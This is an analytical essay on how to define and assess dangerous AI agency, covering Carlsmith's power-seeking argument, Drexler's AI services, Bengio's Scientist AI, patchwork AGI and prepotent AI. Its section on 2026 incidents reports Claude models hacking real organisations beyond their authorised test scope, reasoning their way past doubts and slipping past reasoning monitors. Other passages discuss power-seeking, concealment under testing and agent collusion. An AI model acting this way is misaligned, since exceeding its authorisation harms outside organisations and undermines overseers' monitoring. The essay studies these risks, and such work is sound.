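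- Autonomy runs from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that does everything without oversight.
- Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter to people.
- Goal complexity runs from no goal, through goals with many parts that a system has to balance and put in order, to goals that it generates for itself.
- Generality runs from a single task, such as one board game, to all human cognitive tasks.

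The efficacy score comes from a grid that combines the amount of impact, from none to comprehensive, with the type of environment: simulated, "mediated" (where people have to act on the AI's output) or physical. A system with limited impact on the physical world scores 3, as does one with comprehensive control of a simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave the scores in the first three columns of scores in the table below. The last column applies their definitions to Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, during a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the exercise should have been sealed off, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet.

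| Part of agency | AlphaGo | Waymo car | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Claude Mythos 5 in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 as planned, 3 or 4 in fact |
| Goal complexity | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 or 4 |

Mythos 5 scores 4 for autonomy because it worked for at least ten hours without human input. It also scores 4 for goal complexity because it pursued a long chain of intermediate goals, though none of them went beyond the exercise. Its score for generality depends on how people count domains, a problem DeepMind's levels also have.

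The agent's efficacy rose when a network error let it reach real computers, although the model had not changed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that new tools or a new setting can alter a system's profile. The exact score is uncertain because the grid has no obvious place for an agent that directly reaches other people's computers but touches no physical object.

### Carlsmith's APS systems

Carlsmith wanted to identify the kind of agent that might take power from humanity. His APS systems meet three conditions, each of which his argument needs:

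- *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. A system without it might seek power but would be unlikely to gain enough to threaten humanity.
- *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Power is useful for almost any objective, but this gives a system a reason to seek power only if it chooses actions for their results.
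- *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo's model of the world covers only the Go board, so it cannot plan to stop someone from switching it off.

An APS system need not be superintelligent, improve itself or have one fixed goal, and it may consist of many smaller systems that do no planning of their own. Carlsmith tried to define APS systems by conditions that a dangerous system would have to meet, and accepted that some fairly harmless systems would meet them too. He doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

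His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. People become able to build APS systems at an affordable cost.
2. They have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause, for example, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
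5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021, Carlsmith estimated the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of the argument's premises. Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65%, so his original total implies a combined probability of about 8% for the other five, which is what five premises at 60% each would give. People can therefore think every premise more likely than not and still consider the catastrophe unlikely. Raising each of those five premises from 60% to 70% would increase the total from 5% to 11%.

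### Whether danger depends on agency

Carlsmith focuses on agents partly because of a contrast with nuclear accidents. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would work against people trying to stop it, and might be more intelligent than they are. An AI that doesn't seek power can still do great harm, but only with the power it already has, and it won't try to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to correct the problem before it became an existential catastrophe.

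He grants that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy than radiation. A virus can evolve to evade a vaccine without planning, so resistance to human efforts does not require agency. But a virus can evolve this resistance only once people are using the vaccine, while a planner might anticipate the vaccine and sabotage the laboratory.

Misuse is a more important exception, since a person with harmful aims will resist being stopped even if the AI has no aims of its own. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sorts risks by whether people, AI or both cause them, and attributes chemical, biological and nuclear attacks to people. Chin therefore lists non-agentic AI as a way to manage risks caused by AI, but not those caused by people.

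A system that has no goals can also cause a disaster. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. If the computers had been able to launch a counterattack without human approval, they could have started a nuclear war.

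A catastrophe could happen without an AI agent, but an AI takeover probably requires one. Agency adds the danger that a system will keep working against people after they discover the problem.

### Whether a tool would stay a tool

If a takeover requires agents, people could try to avoid it by building only tools. Karnofsky discussed this idea in 2012 under the name "tool AI". In Carlsmith's contrast between tools and agents, a tool would predict the results of actions or suggest designs, and people would decide what to do with its output.

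The writer Gwern Branwen replied that people want agents and there is market demand for them. In a 2018 passage that Carlsmith quotes, Branwen says people want to reach their destination without driving, rather than get good advice from Google Maps about which route to drive. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow adoption, but expects the pressure for agents to remain. So far this looks right, since Mitchell and colleagues report that by the end of 2024, companies were marketing agents as the next big advance in AI.

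Another objection is that tools might develop agency by themselves. A system that only answers questions might do so better if it planned which data to examine and which lines of reasoning to follow. Carlsmith thinks training could produce this kind of planning even if developers did not expect it and could not detect it. Simple predictors can also influence the world in unexpected ways. Chan and colleagues give the example of a system that shifts users' interests rather than getting better at predicting them.

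Tools can also become an agent when people combine them. Carlsmith imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several AI systems. One generates plans, another predicts how much each plan would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. Together they act to maximise the company's earnings, although no single system has that goal. Drexler's AI services, which could speed up AI research without any single agent, also raise the question of where agency begins.

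However, people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. Carlsmith notes that driving might have seemed to need a broad understanding of what is going on, which self-driving cars lacked when he wrote. He would be substantially reassured to find that APS systems were not uniquely useful.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a detailed design for AI that would remain a tool in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and "affordances" (the actions open to a system), and that removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate probabilities.

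The system would have two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The other estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true by averaging over the theories.

Bengio and colleagues want to use such a system to check the actions of other AI. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, and a proposed action has a 20% chance of killing someone according to one and no chance according to the other. The average is 10%, so a safeguard with a limit of 1% would block the action. A model that used only the second theory would allow it.

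Several features should keep the system from acquiring goals. Developers would not reward it for anything that happened in the world after it gave an answer. It would start afresh with every question, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next. Finally, a theory containing a hidden agenda would have a lower initial weight because it would need a longer description. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits would divide it by 1,024.

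Even an honest prediction can change what happens. If a trusted AI predicted that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail. If the AI had predicted that the bank was safe, the bank might have survived. Since either prediction could prove correct, the AI would in effect be choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues propose asking the AI what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world. But if this hypothetical contradicted what the system had learned, its probability would be zero. The calculation would then divide zero by zero, and any answer would be equally valid.

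Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that users could misuse a Scientist AI to design weapons, or turn it into an agent. A user could turn it into an agent by asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. They suggest guarding against misuse with laws, treaties and a second copy of the system that screens questions and answers.

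In 2026, Bengio's team published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a formal argument that the predictor would not itself be an agent. They were responding to the concern that training can make systems goal-directed in ways their designers never intended, as explained in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) by LawZero, the non-profit that released the work. *Safety from Honesty* accepts that people could still use the predictor as part of an agentic system. Any agency the system needed would come from a separate program with safeguards around it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how this program would receive a goal, make a plan and propose actions, such as installing a software update, while the predictor forecast their consequences.

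This is less ambitious than AI without agents, and it is partly a concession to Branwen's point about demand. It would still be an improvement, because people could read the goal they had given the outer program instead of inferring what training had instilled. But the goal might still be bad. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the approach will run into the same kind of alignment failures as agentic AI. That seems too strong for a predictor that only answers questions, but plausible for one that helps another program pursue a badly chosen goal. It is also uncertain whether the design would work at scale, since by 2025 researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories about particular subjects.

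### The call to stop short of full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face would allow some agents but think developers should not build fully autonomous ones. They distinguish five levels by how much control a model has over the program it runs in. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written; at the third, it decides which tools to use; and at the fourth, it decides what to do next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

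They compared the possible benefits and risks at each of these levels for values including privacy, security and safety. More autonomy can make a system more helpful, but they found that risks to people grow as users give up control, and they saw no clear benefit in full autonomy. At the first four levels, developers decide what code an agent can use and can prevent it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around these restrictions in a way nobody foresaw.

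Some supporters of AGI expect it to be fully autonomous and hope that it will solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over AGI too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel largely agree, and consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system is completely contained, reliably aligned and very limited in what it can do.

Mitchell and colleagues do not make it entirely clear which systems they want to rule out. Their table of levels counts any model that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous. That would include a coding agent that writes a ten-line test and runs it on an isolated computer. Elsewhere they add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude this agent. The narrower definition is more reasonable, but it means a system's level depends on whether its constraints work.

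### The 2026 intrusions

Constraints failed during several of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, in transcripts that its first scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The September assessment covers all four incidents, including the Mythos 5 test. In each case the model was instructed to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and wrongly told that it had no internet access.

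In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Researchers tested this by replaying parts of the incidents with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was dealing with real systems, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but was about as willing to attack. It refrained only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it to do so.

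Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to hide evidence of what the models had done. It is less certain that the models' explanations were candid. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers said no outside observer would see its answers. The assessment leaves out a separate incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases independently.

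These incidents partly support Carlsmith's focus on planning. The models worked around obstacles for many hours and gained access to systems because it helped them with their task. This resembles the start of the process he describes, in which a system acquires power as a means to another end. But there was no sign of the later stages, as the models pursued nothing beyond the exercise and some tried to stop it.

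Autonomy and efficacy explain more of the harm. If a person had needed to approve every action affecting an outside system, there is a good chance they would have noticed the mistake. Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the intrusions whatever the models were trying to do. The models also needed skill at hacking, which is a critical capability rather than a kind of agency. People supplied the aim by instructing the models to attack something, in exercises that ran without the usual safeguards.

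The incidents also weaken Carlsmith's contrast with nuclear contamination. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have failed to flag Mythos 5 because, based on its stated reasons, they judged that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to evade oversight, but its biased reasoning could have defeated a safeguard much as deliberate deception would. People may therefore be slower to notice and correct systems that do not seek power than Carlsmith's argument suggests.

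For now, the evidence favours judging agents by their autonomy and efficacy. Before a test begins, an evaluator can check how long a system may work without approval and which computers it can reach. Recklessness is harder to detect in advance, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The incidents do not show whether more capable agents would seek power for purposes nobody had given them.

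## Drexler's model of AI as services

Drexler wrote his 2019 report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute partly to challenge the assumption, made in most warnings about agents, that the most capable AI will itself be an agent. In his alternative, "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job can together provide everything people might want from a superintelligence.

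### From automated research to services

Drexler starts from how AI improves today, which is through research and development done by people. This work consists of many separate technical tasks, such as designing a network, choosing a training method and testing the result. If AI keeps advancing, it will speed up and eventually automate every task that people do, including the tasks of AI research.

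The automation of AI research had begun in a small way when Drexler wrote. Researchers were using automated search to choose the settings that govern how a network learns and to design networks that outperformed hand-built ones. People still had to decide what the programs should search through. Drexler expected human insight to remain necessary for some time, but thought turning an insight into a working system would take less and less labour. Progress could therefore accelerate long before automation was complete.

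This research produces services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client. The client can be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, one component supplies perception and another uses it to plan a route.

The most important service is developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new type of scan. One system clarifies the request with the hospital, another proposes designs, and others build the software, look for faults and monitor it in use. None of these systems can read the scan, but together they can produce software that can. Drexler regards this open-ended ability to develop new capabilities as a form of general intelligence. In a 2018 talk, he said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" has the same role as "general" in AGI.

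### A translator with superhuman knowledge

Drexler's main example is translation. A system will translate a chemistry textbook better if it understands chemistry, and a novel better if it understands human motives. The best possible translator might therefore know more about the world than any person. Yet its only task is to turn one piece of text into another, and it is done when the translation is finished. He adds that if developers train the system for efficiency as well as quality, it will have no computation to spare for anything else.

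The example supports Drexler's claim that broad knowledge does not make a system an agent. It also depends on training producing exactly what developers want. If developers rewarded a translation system for pleasing its readers, it might learn to soften passages that readers dislike.

Translation is also an unusually well-defined task, because the client supplies the text and there is a clear end point. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a *Book Review* (2019) of the report, asked how far agency can be separated from thinking when a task is less well-defined. People working on a hard problem decide which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part to work on first. Alexander noted that AI had so far solved difficult problems without directing its own inquiries in this way, but wondered whether systems that could do so would eventually overtake the rest.

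### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler argues that an intelligence explosion could come from separate programs that improve one another, without any single system that rewrites itself. A program that designs better chips can speed up the training of a program that designs better networks, which can in turn improve the chip-design program. Many writers have imagined the explosion as one system rewriting itself since Good described machines that design better machines.

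Suppose a collection of tools takes 12 months to produce its next generation, and each later generation takes 20% less time than the one before. The next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and any number of generations takes less than 60 months in total, because 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60. In reality, some physical limit would stop the process. Development can speed up this way without any tool modifying itself or having improvement as a goal.

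Drexler also thinks a self-improving agent would be harder to build, since developers would have to combine every research skill in one system without improving performance. In the usual takeover story, the system becomes good at building AI before it becomes good at seizing power, so its developers could use it before then to speed up their ordinary research.

This is a convincing argument that rapid improvement does not require an agent, but a less convincing one that rapid improvement would be safe. Drexler believes that basic research needs little human supervision, because a better training method affects nobody until someone builds an application with it. But the Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026 did so during tests, and testing is one of the development tasks he wants to automate. A fast, automated laboratory could therefore do harm before it released anything. Drexler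 also warned that automated research could bring familiar dangers, such as criminal use and economic disruption, sooner than people expect.

### Whether a group of agents is itself an agent

Many services would be agents with limited tasks. According to Drexler, people who discussed AI safety informally often assumed that a group of highly rational agents would act as a single, more powerful agent. He calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak".

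The assumption draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some score, called its utility function. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Drexler points out that this implies little. An agent that acts only once or does nothing cannot make inconsistent choices, and a translator can meet the theorem's conditions by maximising the quality of the page it is translating.

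Even if every member of a group is consistent, the group may not be. Imagine that three services vote on three plans:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Speed | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility function for the group would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

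Drexler wants to use such disagreements. One system can propose a plan while another is rewarded for finding faults in it, and the client can consult either separately. He thinks developers can prevent the two from colluding by making them different from each other and keeping them fixed, since a system that never changes cannot adapt its behaviour to a partner's.

This shows that a group of agents need not have a goal, but not that it will lack one. People with conflicting aims form companies that pursue profit for decades. If a business tried thousands of combinations of services and kept the most profitable, it could end up with one that pursued money relentlessly, though nobody had designed it to. Drexler accepts this, noting that evolution produced powerful agents from simpler systems and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

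A group of agents can also cause trouble without a common goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Those agents all belonged to one model family, so the results do not refute Drexler's claim about diverse, fixed systems. But they suggest that developers have to create the conditions he describes, because agents will not reliably restrain one another by default.

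### Whether a general agent would be worth building

Drexler's third argument is that commercial and military rivalry provides little reason to build a general agent that modifies itself. People value AI for what it does, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and no single job requires every ability. Services could do anything that a general agent could, because they include the service of coordinating other services. They would also be easier to check, because engineers could test a vision component by itself or give the same problem to several competing systems.

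Part of this is true by definition. If "comprehensive" means every possible service, an agent cannot add to the list. But an agent might still do the same jobs faster, more cheaply or better, and critics concentrated on that possibility. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), quotes three of them:

- Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed that in vision and language, systems trained as a whole had beaten systems with a structure that people had designed. He expected services to come first, and a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.
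- Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, posed a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, and the weaker each one is, the harder it is to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.
- Peter McCluskey considered a project to cure cancer, which Drexler would have people divide into smaller jobs that they can check. The checking might delay a cure by hours or by months. McCluskey knew of no realistic case in which the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but found this one close enough to be "unsettling".

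Hanson replies that people have made a similar mistake about firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms, but most scholars no longer believe that unregulated firms would grow that large. Firms tend to do work themselves if it needs close coordination with their main decisions or if a useful contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise, buying from someone else is usually more efficient. Hanson expects AI services to stay separate for similar reasons, unless tasks turn out to be very "lumpy", meaning hard to split up efficiently.

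The comparison with firms is a useful check on the idea that bigger is always better, but AI differs from a firm in ways that favour large systems offering many services. A developer that has already trained a model on both law and chemistry can offer the second service at little extra cost, while a company expanding into those fields has to hire lawyers and chemists.

Alexander finds much of Drexler's picture appealing. He writes that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. But he thinks that if services are less effective than agents, people will eventually feel pressure to build agents, and he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees.

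Part of Drexler's answer is that people in charge want to stay in charge. In his talk he used the example of war, a hard case because a machine may have to make tactical decisions faster than any person could. Strategy, he argued, unfolds slowly enough for commanders to choose between options with different balances of military effect, civilian deaths and international opinion. This is plausible for generals, who would lose power by handing over those choices, but less so for the customers Branwen had in mind, who want a job done rather than advice about it. Commanders would also keep very little control if they always accepted the system's top recommendation.

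### The risks Drexler accepts

The report devotes a chapter to the dangers of AI services. These services could give criminals and hostile governments new abilities, and disrupt employment, privacy and military security even when nobody intends harm. Companies could sell seductive products that harm the people who welcome them. Services could also interact in ways that resemble a dangerous agent, and they would make it easier to build such an agent deliberately, such as a system that pursues money without limit.

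Alexander connects these dangers to Paul Christiano's concern that AI will serve measurable aims better than vague ones. A service can easily learn to increase clicks or profits, but the goal of giving users something of real value is much harder to specify. Services that work as intended could therefore strengthen a company's worst tendencies.

Drexler still expects people to build general agents. Because so many want to create AGI, he thinks it likely that it "will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented". He hopes that by then people will have superintelligent services that can help them design safe agents and contain unsafe ones.

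This hope depends on the order in which services arrive. A system that finds flaws in software might need only a narrow skill, whereas repairing those flaws everywhere requires thousands of organisations to cooperate. A government might also build a powerful agent early because its rivals had not yet prepared their defences, and the agent would then offer compelling value, at least to that government.

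### Drexler's reassessment in 2023

Drexler returned to the report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its abstract model still fitted AI development well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, but a single general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He responded that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can fit one model to many narrow roles with further training or instructions.

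Drexler also revised his view of agents. Language models had shown how one system could have a broad range of abilities, which significantly weakened his argument that a unified agent would be more complicated to build. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to develop them. A model with no goals of its own could also readily play the role of a system that had them.

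Drexler wanted safety researchers to consider services as well as agents, without dismissing the concern about agents. He thought dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably, in the world he described. But he knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised collection of systems. He expected the main threat to come from people with bad aims or too little care.

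The reassessment means that the 2019 report can't be used as a forecast that agents will not arrive. It also changes what makes a service safe. A program that can only translate cannot plan a burglary, whatever anyone types into it, but a general model used as a translator may well be able to. The general model's safety therefore depends on how reliably it keeps to translating, even when the text contains instructions to do something else.

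### General models working in teams

By late 2026 the leading companies were selling general models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that helped engineers with large software migrations, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Anthropic offers access to it in two versions. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. These are distinct services, but they share the same underlying abilities and are separated by safeguards. In Drexler's original account, a service would often lack the dangerous ability altogether.

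The way people use these models is closer to what Drexler expected. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude had worked largely on its own for 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described how 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 30 hours with general tools and a shared database. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* that one agent led the other 999 and no person directed them.

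The larger November team was almost nine times faster, but it probably didn't use fewer agent-hours. The September project used dozens of agents. Even 100 agents working for 11 days would have put in 26,400 agent-hours, while the November team would have put in 30,000 if all its members worked throughout. The comparison is rough because the November team also used a newer model.

Shah was right that general systems would outperform collections of narrow ones, and Drexler was right that large projects would still divide work among many workers. The Fermat project also had the kind of limits Drexler recommends, because people chose the task and a proof checker could establish when it was finished, but both the workers and the manager were agents.

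Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents give some support to Drexler's preference for clear roles. In them, agents worked together efficiently when they treated one another as tools, with a definite request and result, but did worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This result may apply only to the models of August 2026, and developers have good reason to train agents to cooperate more freely.

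### General ability spread over many systems

AGI might first appear as a network of agents that can together do what none of them can do alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call this "patchwork AGI" and credit Drexler with an earlier version of the idea. Their example is a financial report, which a group of agents could produce even if no single agent could. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse trends, and a fourth assigns these jobs and combines the results.

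Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow for economic reasons. A leading model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper systems that are good enough and pay for software that sends each job to the right one. The networks may also include people. If the agents set the objectives and hire human experts only for narrow jobs or physical work, they still count the network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

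The paper is less reassuring than Drexler about groups of agents. It compares them to corporations, whose aims may differ from their members', and suggests that such groups could carry out strategies beyond any member's ability. Drexler's voting argument doesn't rule this out, because a group with a good manager doesn't have to decide anything by vote.

A patchwork AGI could also be hard to notice. Tests on individual agents might miss it, as with a collective superintelligence. Its abilities could build up gradually or jump when someone introduced a better way to assign tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest problems that groups of agents can solve, and watching for clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information and stay together. This would require access to records held by many competing companies.

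They propose four layers of protection: designed markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The markets would be cut off from the open internet and real financial systems, and people would check outputs before they took effect. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three checkers misses a dangerous plan 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. Three copies of the same model might all miss it nearly 10% of the time.

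Agents may be copies of one model, which Tomašev and colleagues consider an advantage because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But being copies also makes them poor at catching one another's mistakes. A company that builds a team of 1,000 identical agents can coordinate them easily, but it loses much of the independent checking that Drexler's case for safety relies on.

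## Defining AI by what makes it dangerous

A team of 1,000 agents, a single superintelligence and an economy full of AI services have little in common, but people might fear each of them because nobody could stop it. Critch and Krueger (2020) built a concept around that fear in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They count any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, whether or not the units cooperate or come from the same developer, so the concept applies whether Drexler or his critics are right about agents.

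### Prepotent AI

AI is *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- The change is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. Giving the change a different form doesn't count as stopping it.

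The first condition roughly matches Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, though it sets a higher bar because it adds together all of humanity's effects on the planet. The second condition makes prepotent AI a subset of transformative AI. Within that subset, Critch and Krueger call AI *unsurvivable* if it would create conditions in which the human species could not survive.

Because each category lies inside the one before, the world can only cross the thresholds in a fixed order, though it might cross two or three of them at once:

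| What people have deployed | What they can still do |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Perhaps stop or reverse the change |
| Prepotent AI | Perhaps steer the change, but not stop it |
| Unsurvivable AI | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

A system can cross a threshold long after its release, for example by acquiring a new ability while people are using it. The second threshold resembles Kokotajlo's point of no return but is not quite the same, because people who could no longer stop a change might still be able to steer it away from disaster.

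Critch and Krueger expect prepotent AI to be unsurvivable unless people work hard to make it safe. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, while machines already operate under the sea and on Mars. A large enough change to any of these conditions could kill everyone. Critch and Krueger compare the result to a planet generated at random, where humans would most likely die.

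This is a good argument about unplanned side effects. But developers don't choose systems at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort people put into safety, though they don't estimate how much would be enough.

### Three abilities and a virus

A system could be prepotent without being superintelligent. Critch and Krueger look instead for "minimum viable existential risks", and suggest three abilities that might each be enough to make AI unstoppable:

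- *Technological autonomy* is the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research. Such a system might build prepotent AI, or expand its own industry until people were as helpless as other animals are against human industry.
- *Replication speed* is the ability to make copies and use up physical resources faster than people can intervene.
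- *Social acumen* is the ability to manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

Critch and Krueger illustrate replication speed with a biological virus. A virus takes apart its host's cells for materials to copy itself, and the host may die as a side effect. The virus is not more intelligent than the host in any ordinary sense. It only has to overwhelm or evade the immune system, a single, narrow problem.

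The speed at which a program copies itself could matter more than its intelligence. If a program and all its copies each made one new copy a day, there would be more than a billion copies in 30 days. At one new copy a month, that growth would take two and a half years, which would give people much longer to notice and respond.

The virus is evidence that something unintelligent can kill, but it is weaker evidence that people could not stop such a thing. A program can spread only to computers, which people can disconnect. To consume the Earth's physical resources, it would also need to control machines that dig, build and generate power.

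The precedent for social acumen has a similar weakness. Critch and Krueger point to the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to Hitler's influential use of language at a time of unrest. Persuasion can contribute to mass murder, but other countries defeated Hitler's government by force. A prepotent system would have to persuade its opponents too, or leave them unable to resist.

### Can anyone recognise prepotence?

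The direct way to test whether people can stop a system is to deploy it and try, but failure would mean the loss of control that the test was meant to rule out. A trial in a sealed laboratory is safer, but success would show only that people can stop the system there. Evaluators therefore have to infer prepotence from a system's abilities, and Critch and Krueger think this would take a rigorous scientific theory.

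Testing can also favour systems that hide what they can do. Suppose that 10 of a developer's 100 experimental systems are dangerous and a safety test catches nine of them. The developer discards those nine and keeps the tenth, which may have passed because it was the best at concealing its abilities, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone.

Even a correct judgment about whether a system is prepotent can go out of date, because prepotence depends on people as well as machines. Critch and Krueger describe a conflict that destroys so many resources, or so much cooperation, that humanity can no longer control or survive a system it could have survived before, even though nobody has altered the system.

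The second condition also excludes some changes that people would never stop in practice. If all governments together could shut down a harmful AI industry, but rivalry prevents them from ever agreeing to, the industry is not prepotent. This keeps the definition clear, since nobody has to predict politics to apply it. But it may make little difference to the people harmed whether stopping the industry was impossible or just never happened.

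Willing extinction raises a related problem. Critch and Krueger note that AI could lead humanity to extinction even if people could have saved themselves at every point. Suppose people come to prefer AI companions to families, and the population halves every 30 years. After 33 halvings, or roughly 1,000 years, eight billion people would dwindle to about one. The Earth would remain habitable throughout, so the AI would not count as unsurvivable.

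Critch and Krueger place such cases between prepotent and unsurvivable AI, but the companions may not be prepotent, because people could agree to switch them off. Critch and Krueger say that willing extinction may be very important, but they do not focus on it.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Critch and Krueger also set aside hazardous technologies that AI might help people invent, such as new biological weapons. AI companies' safety frameworks begin with these dangers. These policies identify dangerous abilities and set out what the company will do if a model acquires one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

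OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields and sets two thresholds in each:

| Field | "High" threshold | "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cyber attack | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | It finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
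| AI research | It is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career assistant | It is a superhuman research scientist, or it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

A model at the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, it also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards.

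The weapons thresholds are based on how much a model adds to what people could already do, so the result depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. If it used the previous model as the baseline instead, danger could build up unnoticed. Suppose novices have a 1% chance of making a weapon, and each of five successive models raises it by three percentage points. Each increase looks small, but together they raise the chance to 16%.

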